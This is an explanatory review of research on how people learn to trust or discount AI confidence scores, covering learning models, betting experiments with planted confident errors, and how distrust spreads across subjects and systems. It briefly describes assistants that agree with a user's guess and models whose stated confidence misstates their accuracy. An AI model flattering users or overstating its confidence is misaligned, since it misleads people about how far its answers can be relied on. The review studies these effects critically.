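Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that confidence persuades partly because a human adviser who overclaims can be blamed for it. Speakers can mislead, so listeners need a reason to believe them. A speaker who sounds sure gives them one, because she commits herself to the message and risks more damage to her reputation, or a more direct penalty, if it proves unreliable. On this account, a person who trusts a confident speaker less after an error is partly imposing the penalty she risked by sounding sure.

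An AI assistant has no stake comparable to a human adviser's. The company that sells it may lose a customer, but the company loses no more when an answer begins with "undoubtedly" than when it begins with "I think". So before seeing any track record, people have less reason to believe a confident assistant than a confident person. They would still have some reason if the assistant's confident answers were right more often than its hedged ones, but a new user doesn't know whether they are.

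Blame may also explain part of the extra loss of credibility after confident errors. In Sah and colleagues' studies, that loss appeared in participants' ratings of whether they liked the adviser, but not in how far they followed the advice. Blame could also have played a part in the witness experiments, because a witness who is sure of something false can seem careless or dishonest. If blame contributes, a machine should lose less credibility than a person for the same confident error. But the Bayesian benchmark predicts a larger loss after a confident error even without blame, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would take an experiment that gave a person and a machine identical records and wording.

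Other findings can be explained by the advisers' track records alone. Participants followed advisers less after five wrong answers, however confident the advisers had been, and would presumably do the same with a faulty measuring instrument. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could learn which adviser's confidence was more informative by noticing which answers it came with, whatever they thought of the adviser's motives. But people may not weigh the same record equally, since in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* a good record raised trust in AI advisers more than in human ones.

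Using agreement in place of feedback doesn't depend on reputation either, but it requires the adviser's mistakes to be independent of the user's. An assistant that tends to agree with its user doesn't meet that condition, and the same paper lists agreeableness among the chatbot features that could lead to misplaced trust. Suppose the woman types "that's a kestrel, isn't it?" and the assistant agrees. If she is sure it's a kestrel, she will count the answer in the assistant's favour, although it only repeated her own opinion.

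## Learning to read an AI's confidence score over fifty rounds

Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn from an AI's track record whether its confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, and whether they still can when the AI misstates its confidence.

Two hundred people each completed 50 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a display of dots and an AI's confidence score for its answer about them. The dots gave her no usable information, so she couldn't work out the answer herself. She predicted whether the AI was right, then immediately learned whether it was. A round typically took less than 11 seconds.

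The AI was right half the time, so a participant who ignored its confidence score would have correctly predicted whether the AI was right in about half of the rounds. To do reliably better, she had to use the score. The share of rounds she predicted correctly therefore measures how well she used it.

Li and Steyvers divided the participants among four versions of the score: standard, overconfident, underconfident and reversed. In the reversed version, a higher score meant the answer was more likely to be wrong.

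| Version of the score | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

An ideal observer who knew exactly how the score related to the truth would have reached 97% accuracy. People in the first three groups ended up about four-fifths of the way from chance to that accuracy, and by then it made little difference whether their AI had overstated or understated its confidence.

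The score came to matter more with use when participants learned the truth after every round, the score was highly informative, and its relation to the truth stayed the same throughout.

### A model of the learning

To describe what changed from round to round, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of each person's beliefs. Call the AI's stated confidence *c*, and call the participant's own belief about how likely the answer is to be right *v*, her perceived accuracy. The model works in log-odds, here with natural logarithms, so a 50% chance is 0, a 90% chance is about 2.2 and a 10% chance is about −2.2. A straight line then relates the two:

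log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(*c*)

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is confidence sensitivity. Someone with a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1 takes every score at face value. With a higher *b*, she trusts the AI more at every score. If *w* is 0, she ignores the score, and if *w* is negative, she trusts the AI less as its score rises.

At first, participants thought middling answers were more likely to be right than the AI's confidence score indicated, and differences in the score affected their estimates less than they should have. In every group, *b* began at about 0.6 and *w* between 0.45 and 0.65. With a *b* of 0.62 and a *w* of 0.6, a participant who sees a score of 50% thinks the answer is 65% likely to be right, and one who sees 90% thinks it is 87% likely.

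After each round the model compares the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with *v*. The difference is the prediction error, and both quantities move in proportion to it:

new *b* = *b* + (learning rate for *b*) × (outcome − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + (learning rate for *w*) × (outcome − *v*) × log-odds(*c*)

This rule is a version of one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain Pavlovian conditioning. Under it, people learn more from surprising events than from expected ones.

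The second equation has an extra factor, log-odds(*c*), because an outcome is informative about the score only if the score was above or below 50%. At 50% the factor is 0, so the outcome doesn't change *w*. At 90% a right answer raises *w* and a wrong one lowers it. Below 50% the factor is negative, so a right answer lowers *w* and a wrong one raises it. For example, a right answer at 10% is evidence that low scores don't mean much.

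The model has two learning rates, and each takes one value after right answers and another after wrong ones. Li and Steyvers estimated these four values separately for each version of the score.

### What the groups had learned by round 50

In the standard, overconfident and underconfident groups, *w* rose from around 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9. Baseline trust went different ways. It fell to −1.9 when the AI was overconfident, rose to 2.5 when it was underconfident, and slipped to 0.27 with the standard score. Putting the overconfident group's averages into the first equation, with a *w* of 2.8 at the end, gives these beliefs:

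| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy at the start | 65% | 70% | 76% | 81% | 87% |
| Perceived accuracy at round 50 | 13% | 32% | 62% | 88% | 99% |

The difference in participants' belief between a confidence score of 50% and one of 90% grew from 22 points at the start to 86 by the end.

Although the AI was overconfident, these participants trusted its 90% answers more at the end than at the beginning. An AI can be overconfident on average even when its highest-scored answers are almost always correct, and the group seems to have learned something like this. They stopped trusting answers with middling scores but kept trusting those with high scores.

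The same arithmetic gives the cut-off, the score at which a person thinks the answer is as likely to be right as wrong. For the overconfident group, it started at about 26%, so members expected almost everything the AI produced to be right. This fits their poor accuracy of 55% in the first ten rounds. By round 50, their cut-off had risen to about 66%. The underconfident group's cut-off ended at about 29%, close to where it had begun. That group had little need to move it and mostly learned to be surer of its predictions for scores above and below it.

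Li and Steyvers read the learning rates as a sign that people pay most attention to the feedback that reveals most about the AI.

| Group | Rate for *b* after a right answer | Rate for *b* after a wrong answer | Rate for *w* after a right answer | Rate for *w* after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

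With an underconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after successes, which are surprising when an AI understates its confidence, than after failures. The two rates were closer in the standard and reversed groups.

One difficulty with this reading is that a participant in round 1 doesn't know which group she is in, so she can't yet know which outcomes deserve the most attention. The rates describe a whole session, so they may partly reflect changes in how people learned as it went on, or differences in what the groups saw, and a single set of rates can't separate the two. The rates also don't show how the same person would react to a new assistant.

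### One confident error in the model

The overconfident group's average rates can illustrate how a single error carries through the equations, though possibly no participant behaved this way.

A person with a baseline trust (*b*) of 0.62 and a sensitivity (*w*) of 0.6 sees an answer with a score of 90%. She thinks it is 87% likely to be right, but it is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.87. Her baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.87, or 0.40, to 0.22. Her sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.2, or about 0.10, to 0.50. She now thinks the next answer scored 90% is 79% likely to be right.

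If the wrong answer had come with a score of 50%, she would have been less surprised, because she thought answers with that score were only 65% likely to be right. Her sensitivity would not have changed, and her estimate for answers scored 90% would have fallen only to 84%.

Now suppose that the confident error is followed by a right answer at 90%.

| Stated confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
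| At the start | 65% | 76% | 87% |
| After a wrong answer at 90% | 55% | 66% | 79% |
| After a right answer at 90% follows | 57% | 72% | 87% |

One success brings her belief in 90% answers back to where it was. The Bayesian user in the earlier calculation needed six, and recovery was also slower when Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet money. She recovers quickly because the success mainly raises her sensitivity, which has a high learning rate after right answers. Her baseline trust stays low, at 0.28, so her belief in 50% answers is still eight points down. The gap between her belief in confident and hedged answers is therefore wider after the error and the success, at 30 points instead of 22, whereas the Bayesian user's gap narrowed after a confident error.

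The quick recovery is implied by fitted equations. Li and Steyvers did not test it by placing a confident error at a chosen round and observing what followed, so it could be wrong even if the equations describe the whole session well.

The order of outcomes also matters in the model. If the right answer at 90% comes first and the wrong one second, she ends at 84% instead of 87%. Her learning rates never shrink, so an error in round 500 would lower her trust as much as an equally surprising one in round 5. Unless the AI model behind the assistant may have changed, this makes her overreact to the most recent outcomes.

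The equations also require each person's beliefs to move a little after every round, which is doubtful. In the data behind *The Belief Update Gate*, most ratings of an AI didn't move at all after feedback, and 76.4% of changes were smaller than five points. Ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected. But people who change their minds in occasional jumps, at different times, can produce a smooth average, so the equations may describe the group better than any individual.

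### People who couldn't reverse the scale

The reversed group began at 42%, worse than chance, because its members assumed, like everyone else, that a higher score meant a better answer. Their average sensitivity fell from 0.59 to −1.2, which suggests they had learned to read the score backwards.

Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if their accuracy over rounds 31 to 50 was above 60%. By that test, 44% of the group with the reversed score did not learn, against fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Learners in the reversed group ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15 and non-learners with 0.01. The group's final accuracy of 69% therefore describes few of its members. If non-learners were right about half the time, learners must have been right about 84% of the time, nearly as often as people with the standard score.

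The cutoff of more than 12 correct answers is rough because it is based on 20 rounds. Someone who was guessing would pass it about 13% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 70% would miss it about 23% of the time. Still, misclassification can't explain a gap as large as 44% versus 15%.

Learners and non-learners started with similar beliefs but differed in how fast their sensitivity to the AI's confidence changed, especially after errors, when the learning rate was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. If both started with average beliefs, one wrong answer given with 90% confidence would lower a learner's sensitivity from 0.59 to about −0.37, reversing how they read the confidence scale, but would lower a non-learner's only to 0.56. The two groups updated their baseline trust at about the same rate, so non-learners were not simply inattentive to feedback.

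Non-learners also moved away from their first belief. Their sensitivity of 0.01 means that by the end they were ignoring the score. This was an improvement, since following it would have made them wrong more often than right. But they didn't notice that a reliably misleading score is as useful as a reliably accurate one, because it can be read in reverse.

### Watching advisers and correcting for them later

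An earlier experiment with human advisers had a less encouraging result. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched two fictional players guess, 120 times, whether an alien figure was in the left or the right picture. Each player marked a guess on a slider from "I don't know" to "Definitely left" or "Definitely right", and the screen then showed the true location. Every 30 rounds, participants also saw each player's accuracy and average confidence.

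Then the participants bet on 60 new rounds themselves. They saw the two players' guesses, which always disagreed, but not the pictures, and they got no feedback until the end.

In one pairing, both players were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other reported confidence about 15 points too low. A participant who corrected for this would have sided with the underconfident player unless the calibrated player's reported confidence was more than 15 points higher. But participants leaned slightly towards the calibrated player even when both reported the same confidence. In another pairing, where one player was overconfident, participants on average followed whichever player reported more confidence in that round, though individuals varied widely.

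When two players claimed the same confidence but differed in accuracy, participants required roughly 15 points more confidence from the less accurate player before siding with that player, which was almost exactly the right amount. So participants learned who was more accurate, but they didn't learn to correct for the exaggeration in an overconfident player's claims.

Several differences could explain why Li and Steyvers's participants did better. They made a prediction and got feedback in every round, whereas Stanciu and Fiser's participants watched other people being tested and then had to apply what they had seen without feedback. They also had only one source to learn about, instead of two to compare, and the confidence score they saw separated right answers from wrong ones much more sharply. Finally, they could do well by predicting "right" above a cut-off of about 66% and "wrong" below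 it, without concluding that the AI was overconfident.

Learning to use an AI's confidence score well may be separate from noticing what is wrong with it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those who worked with an underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. Participants adopted the overconfident AI's suggestions 70% of the time, while a different group adopted a well-calibrated AI's suggestions 57% of the time.

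Stanciu and Fiser also suggest why, in Sah and colleagues' study, an adviser's confidence made no detectable difference to how far people followed the advice. Those advisers were always right or always wrong in the opening rounds, so participants had nothing to gain from tracking confidence round by round. Li and Steyvers set up the opposite case, where participants could gain only by tracking it.

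### How informative real scores are

The experiment's score separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. A useful measure for comparison is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open research problems in geometry. The model listed conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then stated a probability for each and tried to settle them. On the 87 problems that counted, the chance was 71%.

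A score with a figure of 71% would let an ideal observer tell right answers from wrong ones roughly 66% of the time, assuming that half of the answers are right and that scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the ideal observer managed 97%, and even ordinary participants managed more than 85%. Someone using the weaker score would have much less to learn and would need many more rounds to learn it.

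The geometry problems also show that a score can be informative even when a cut-off is useless. The model's average stated probability was 62%, but it solved only 9 of the 87 problems, or 10%. Of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, it solved three. A mathematician who predicted failure every time would have been right nine times in ten, and the scores could hardly have improved on that, though she could still have used them to decide which problems to try first. Khaitan and colleagues point out that the model chose its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so its behaviour on harder problems is unknown. Forecasting the outcome of research is also a harder test than answering everyday questions.

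Confidence scores differ a good deal between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions each and had them state a probability with every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often as its scores rose. Almost all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were either near 25%, which is chance on a question with four options, or between 80% and 100%. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about recalling words from well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions that only someone who had been there could answer.

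Li and Steyvers kept the relation between the score and the truth fixed for all 50 rounds, but this last finding shows that it can vary with the kind of question. A person who learned from spatial puzzles to discount Flash-Lite's scores would be wrong to discount them on the unknowable questions. To read the scores properly, she would need a separate *b*, and perhaps a separate *w*, for each kind of question, and would have to learn each from fewer answers.

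Some scores hardly vary. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested AI models for the company Toryx on reading values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. On harder tasks, in which the models had to find evidence in a folder of documents, Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. His own audit found that several of his conclusions depended on how he graded the answers, but a nearly constant score is a problem in the learning model regardless of the exact accuracy. If *c* is always 98%, log-odds(*c*) is always about 3.9, and the user can learn only the sum *b* + 3.9*w* from experience. She can learn how far to trust the AI, but not whether its score means anything, because she never sees a low one.

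### Fewer errors, slower answers and other people's knowledge

An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 rounds, which gives the user a lot of information in nine minutes. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would take about 500 questions to make as many. Someone who asked it three questions a week would need more than three years, and the company would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

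She would also have to discover all 25 errors. Li and Steyvers told participants the truth immediately in every round, and they expect learning to be harder when the truth comes late or never. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, for example, people learned to tell helpful chatbots from unhelpful ones only if they saw the correct answers.

Participants also had no answer of their own, which Li and Steyvers list as a limitation. A person who knows something about the subject can catch some errors without being told, which should help her learn. But participants saw only the score, while a real answer also comes with an explanation, a tone and sometimes references, any of which could distract her from the score.

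The assistant also gave its confidence as a number. If it had said "probably" or "I think" instead, a user would have had to work out how much confidence each phrase expressed before she could adjust for the assistant's habits. The experiment can't show how long that takes.

Finally, the whole experiment took place in one sitting. Li and Steyvers did not test whether people remembered what they had learned a day later or applied it to another task. Steyvers presented the work again in July 2026, but the summary in the conference programme, MathPsych's *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), describes the same 200 people and 50 rounds.

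## Confident errors placed in a run of reliable answers

The AI in Li and Steyvers' experiment was wrong in half of all rounds, so no single error stood out. To measure how a confident error affects trust, researchers have to place one after a run of reliable answers and see how people treat the answers that follow. Dhuliawala and colleagues did this in 2023 with a betting game and a simulated question-answering system. Their study predates today's assistants, but it remains the most direct measurement of this effect.

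### The betting game

The researchers recruited 297 people online and divided them into nine groups. Each participant played 60 rounds, which took less than seven minutes on average. In each round, participants saw a question, the system's answer and a confidence score. For example, one question asked which painting had turned up in a hidden vault in 2020, and the system answered "The Forgotten Masterpiece" by Michael Chen, with 91% confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right and bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment. Then they found out whether they were right and won or lost their bet.

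The researchers had ChatGPT write questions with a key fact missing, so that nobody could know the answers. One asked about a painting that does not exist. The researchers had first tried real trivia questions, but participants looked up the answers to win more money. With invented questions, the confidence score was the only clue.

Participants staked money on their own verdicts about the system's answers, so someone who was sure an answer was wrong could stake 10 cents on that and win. The researchers use the stake as a proxy for trust, but a high stake means a person thinks she can tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, which isn't quite the same as believing the system will be right.

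A program generated each answer's correctness and score by a fixed recipe:

| Type of round | Share of answers right | Score when right | Score when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confident error | 0% | – | 70–100% |
| Right answer with low confidence | 100% | 10–40% | – |

A control group saw only ordinary rounds. Five groups saw ten ordinary rounds, then 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 confident errors in a row, then ordinary rounds up to round 60. Another group saw five correct answers given with low confidence instead of the errors. The last two groups answered questions on two subjects, and the errors appeared in only one subject.

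### What the errors cost

The control group learned to stake more as the session went on. The group that saw five confident errors started the same way but then staked less, averaging about 5 cents a round against the control group's 7. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group. If those averages cover the whole session, the five rounds with errors could account for up to 8 points of the 11-point gap in accuracy, because almost anyone would misjudge them.

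To isolate the effect of the errors, the researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares each person's bets before and after an event. It fits this equation:

bet in round *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × (1 if *t* is after round 15, otherwise 0) + terms for links between neighbouring rounds

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the steady change per round, and β₂ is the sudden step after the errors. Suppose a woman's bets have been rising by 0.1 cents a round and reach 6 cents in round 10. At that rate she would bet 6.6 cents in round 16. If she bets 5.2 cents instead, β₂ is −1.4 cents, although her bet has fallen by only 0.8 cents since round 10.

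The table gives the step, average bets and share of correct verdicts for each group. Earnings are per round from round 19 onwards, after almost all the planted errors had occurred.

| Confident errors | People | Step in bet | Bet, to round 40 | Verdicts right, to round 40 | Bet, after round 40 | Verdicts right, after round 40 | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
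| 1 | 27 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.24). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 1.3 cents to a rise of about 0.3 cents. One error may have had no effect, or nearly as large an effect as five errors. The group that saw one error was also the smallest, with 27 people. Dhuliawala and colleagues have published the bets and outcomes, so other researchers can recheck the estimate.

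The drop in bets grew with the number of errors up to five, then shrank. Part of the reason may be the cut-off between "before" and "after" at round 15. It is the only cut-off the appendix gives, and it suits only the group with five errors. If the researchers used it for every group, five of the nine errors in the longest run would count as "before". The "before" bets would then include some that had already fallen, so the drop would look smaller. But the cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because average bets after round 40 don't depend on it and have the same pattern. They were 1.5 cents below the control group's after five errors, 1.3 after seven and 1.0 after nine. With about 30 people in each group, differences this small could well be chance.

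Another possible reason is that participants could bet against the system. After nine consecutive wrong answers scored at 70% or more, a participant may conclude that a high score means a wrong answer and bet heavily on that. When ordinary rounds return, she will misjudge right answers with high scores but still bet with some conviction. The nine-error group fits this description, since it bet more than the five-error group even though its verdicts were less accurate both up to round 40 (72% right against 86%) and afterwards (84% against 90%). Only the figures up to round 40 could include the errors themselves.

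Earnings, which reflect both the size of the bets and the quality of the verdicts, fell more steadily as errors increased. From round 19 onwards, the control group won an average of 207 cents, the one-error group 188 and the nine-error group 118.

### Verdicts recovered but stakes did not

After the errors, participants saw ordinary rounds with no apology or explanation, so any return of trust came only from later correct answers. After five errors there were 45 such rounds, and the answer was right in about 31 of them.

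After round 40, the five-error group's verdicts had almost recovered and were right 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the control group. This fits the fast relearning that Li and Steyvers found when a score kept the same meaning throughout. But the group still staked only 5.3 cents a round, compared with the control group's 6.8, and this difference had not narrowed since the first 40 rounds. None of the five error groups clearly closed its gap with the control group.

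This caution cost about 1.2 cents a round, far more than the group lost through its slightly worse verdicts. The group staked 1.5 cents less than the control group, and at 90% accuracy each extra cent staked gains an average of 0.8 cents, because it wins a cent nine times in ten and loses one the other time. A participant who cared only about her expected winnings would have staked all 10 cents whenever she thought her verdict more likely right than wrong. Even the control group staked much less than that, so participants were probably averse to losses or unsure of themselves.

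The five-error group was not necessarily acting out of resentment. A participant might keep a tally of answers with confidence scores of 70% or more. The procedure that generates the answers produces one of these in about a quarter of ordinary rounds, and it is always right.

| Moment in the session | Right answers at 70% or more | Wrong answers at 70% or more | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 10 | 2.6 | 0 | 100% |
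| After round 15 | 2.6 | 5 | 34% |
| After round 40 | 9.2 | 5 | 65% |
| After round 60 | 14.4 | 5 | 74% |

The figures are averages over many possible sessions. By the end, the high-scoring answers the participant has seen were correct well under 100% of the time, compared with 100% for a control participant. She should usually accept those answers, but someone who dislikes losing money would stake less on them. The Bayesian user in the earlier calculation needed six successes to undo one confident error and would need about 30 to undo five.

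Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested how well a participant's history predicts her next bet. A model that predicted the same amount every time missed by 3.2 cents on average, and one given only the current confidence score did barely better, at 2.9 cents. A model also given her past bets and verdicts missed by 2.0 cents. Her average previous bet was the most useful predictor, with about twice the importance of the current score. The researchers conclude that history is key to predicting trust. Some of history's predictive power must come from habit, however, because people who like to bet high will do so before and after an error.

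### Right answers given with low confidence

The 40 people who saw five right answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40% also bet less than the control group afterwards, but the drop was smaller than after five confident errors. A participant who follows the score loses her stake in both cases, either by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore describe users as more forgiving of a system when it is unsure of a right answer than when it is sure of a wrong one.

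The gap may partly come from how often high and low scores appear. In ordinary rounds, scores above 55% appear about half the time and scores below 45% only about a fifth of the time. A participant who has stopped believing high scores will therefore bet less in many more rounds than one who has stopped believing low scores, even if both have lost the same amount of trust in those scores.

Users earned an average of 5.2 cents a round in the control group, 4.2 after correct answers given with low confidence and 4.0 after confident errors. An assistant that hedges its correct answers too often may annoy its users less than one that makes confident errors, but in this game it reduced their earnings almost as much.

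*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ranking from interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29, who were asked to imagine a chatbot whose stated confidence was wrong. They generally found a right answer with low confidence confusing but acceptable, and a wrong answer with high confidence a serious problem. One participant said, "I would probably not use AI again." The bets suggest a milder reaction. One confident error reduced bets of over 6 cents by about half a cent, a drop that could not be distinguished from chance.

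In another experiment, Warren and colleagues had 5,151 people rate a chatbot's answer before and after learning whether it was right. The answers carried different indicators, such as a confidence percentage, a label or a source. These indicators had a small effect on ratings at first, but the effect disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. So when people see a single answer, they may care far more about whether it was right than how sure it sounded. Players in the betting game saw many answers and could learn how reliable the scores were, which gave them more reason to object when a high score misled them.

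### A rule without exceptions

The researchers call the ordinary rounds calibrated because confidence was high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong. By the usual definition, the rounds were not calibrated, since answers shown at 60% confidence were always right and answers shown at 40% were always wrong.

A participant could therefore use a very simple rule:

| Score in an ordinary round | Share of ordinary rounds | Share of those answers right |
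|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 21% | 0% |
| 45–55% | 26% | 67% |
| Above 55% | 53% | 100% |

Someone who accepted every answer scored at 45% or above and rejected the rest would be right about 91% of the time, the best that any rule based on the score could do. The control group reached 92%, so its members had learned nearly all they could about using the score.

In the first ten rounds, a participant would see about five answers with confidence scores above 55%, all of them right. The planted errors that followed had scores between 70% and 100%, so they were the first wrong answers the participant saw with scores above 55%. About half of them scored above 85%, higher than any answer in an ordinary round.

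The errors probably reduced trust more than they would in ordinary use. In the Bayesian calculation, an error reduced trust more the rarer it would be for a well-calibrated assistant. Here the rule allowed no errors, so a single one was enough to refute it. In Sánchez's chart-reading test, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost always confident but wrong about one time in six, so its users would not have had an error-free rule to rely on.

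The errors also came in a row. If a system's error rate is fixed, five consecutive errors are as informative as five scattered over the session, but this isn't true if the rate can change. Five consecutive confident errors, after ten rounds with none, look like a fault that has just begun. When the system returns to normal, a participant who has seen it fail without warning has reason to expect that it could do so again. Scattered errors would look more like a system that is occasionally wrong, which is easier to tolerate. No group saw scattered errors, so the study can't show how much of the lasting caution came from the errors being consecutive.

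The study also lacked a group that saw five hedged errors in a row. In rounds 11 to 15, the five-error group saw both more wrong answers than the control group and higher confidence scores on those answers. In the control group, about 30% of answers were wrong, all with confidence scores of 55% or lower, and bets still rose. This is good evidence that hedged errors do little harm in this game, but participants could profit from a hedged error by betting that it was wrong, whereas a user who gets a hedged wrong answer about a bus time gains nothing.

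Other features of the game probably reduced the harm from the errors. Participants could lose at most 10 cents in a round and couldn't switch assistants. After the errors, the original rule held perfectly again, which made it easy to relearn. Someone who doesn't see such consistent evidence afterward might take longer to recover.

The planted errors barely affected expected calibration error, the standard measure of calibration. This is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and the researchers report values from 0.28% to 0.30% across all groups. (The study's design implies a gap of about 27 points, so these are probably fractions mislabeled as percentages.) A developer who monitored only this figure would not have noticed the errors that made people bet less for the remaining 45 rounds.

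### Errors in a tool without confidence scores

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on how errors affect reliance on an AI tool that doesn't show its confidence. In it, 577 people watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

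The bidding procedure gives people a reason to bid honestly. A participant names the most she would pay to use the tool, and a computer draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as that price, she pays the drawn price and uses the tool. Her bid decides only whether she buys, so she gains nothing by overstating or understating the tool's value to her.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept the same success rate |
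|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27¢ | 45¢ |
| 3 | 24¢ | 35¢ |
| 5 | 21¢ | 25¢ |

The bids fell steadily between the first and last rows, but only by 6 cents, much less than the 20-cent drop in expected reward would justify. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so some may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's. That would make their bids low from the start and less sensitive to the tool's record.

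The failures fell on the simplest diagrams in half of the groups and on the most complex in the other half. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage because they were more surprising, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be chance. This is a reason not to assume that any surprising error will do more damage. The source of the surprise may matter, because a confident error contradicts a signal the user was following, while a failure on an easy task contradicts only her idea of what is easy.

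The experiment can't show whether trust recovers, because participants didn't see how the tool performed on their own prompts until the end. Anthis and colleagues question how far findings from simple tools apply to generative AI, citing the betting game as a study in which the system only made a multiple-choice recommendation.

### How far distrust spreads to other subjects

The last part of the betting study mixed trivia and mathematics questions, and the screen showed the type of each. Confident errors appeared only on the trivia questions for 31 people and only on the mathematics questions for another 31. The researchers then compared bets on the subject that had confident errors with bets on the other.

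Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, and both drops were statistically significant. After a confident mistake about mathematics, people also became more careful about trivia, by a little more than half as much. People who kept one record for the whole system would have lowered both bets equally, while people who kept entirely separate records would not have lowered the second at all. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that a user can hold more than one mental model of the same system.

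It was reasonable for some distrust to spread from one subject to the other, because scores had followed the same rule in both, and its failure in one was evidence that it might fail in the other. But the stake measures a person's confidence in her own verdict, and someone who has just lost money several times may bet less on everything for a while, however much she trusts the system's trivia answers.

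Biswas and colleagues give a second estimate. Their participants used one assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, in an order that varied from person to person. The assistant showed no confidence scores and was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. Its errors came at random points, and none was a dramatic failure. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task went with an opening rating 3 to 4 points higher in the next.

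That figure combines what people learned from the first task with how they already felt about AI. Someone optimistic about AI in general will give high ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first task taught them nothing about the second. These differences between people were large. One extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an opening rating 8.4 points higher.

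A check in the researchers' appendix removes stable differences between people by comparing each person only with herself. The carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.41). But this check is too severe. It uses a person's closing rating in the second task to predict her opening rating in the third, and her opening rating in the second task also influences that closing rating. Because each person changed tasks only twice, this overlap pushes the estimate down.

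The random order of the tasks gives a better answer. Chance determined whether a person did the assistant's worst task or its best just before travel planning, so any difference in her opening rating must come from what she had just seen. According to the appendix, opening ratings rose by 0.88 points for every 10 points of accuracy in the previous task, so someone who had just done the 90% task would start about 5 points higher than someone who had just done the 30% task. Distrust does spread from one task to the next, but only a little after an ordinary run of errors.

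The effect on reliance is even smaller. In the same study, when a person's belief was 10 points higher, the odds that they would hand a question to the AI were about 1.2 times as high. At that rate, a 5-point difference would raise a 60% chance of using the AI to about 62%. Participants' confidence in their own ability had the opposite effect. With belief held constant, a 10-point increase in that confidence multiplied the odds by about 0.86.

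Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, but some of it is reasonable if an assistant's abilities in different subjects are related. They fixed the assistant's accuracy on each task in advance, and participants could not know whether its accuracy on one task predicted its accuracy on the next.

Distrust of one system can also spread to others. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In a 2025 study by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to all AI systems, more strongly than they extended distrust of one person to other people.

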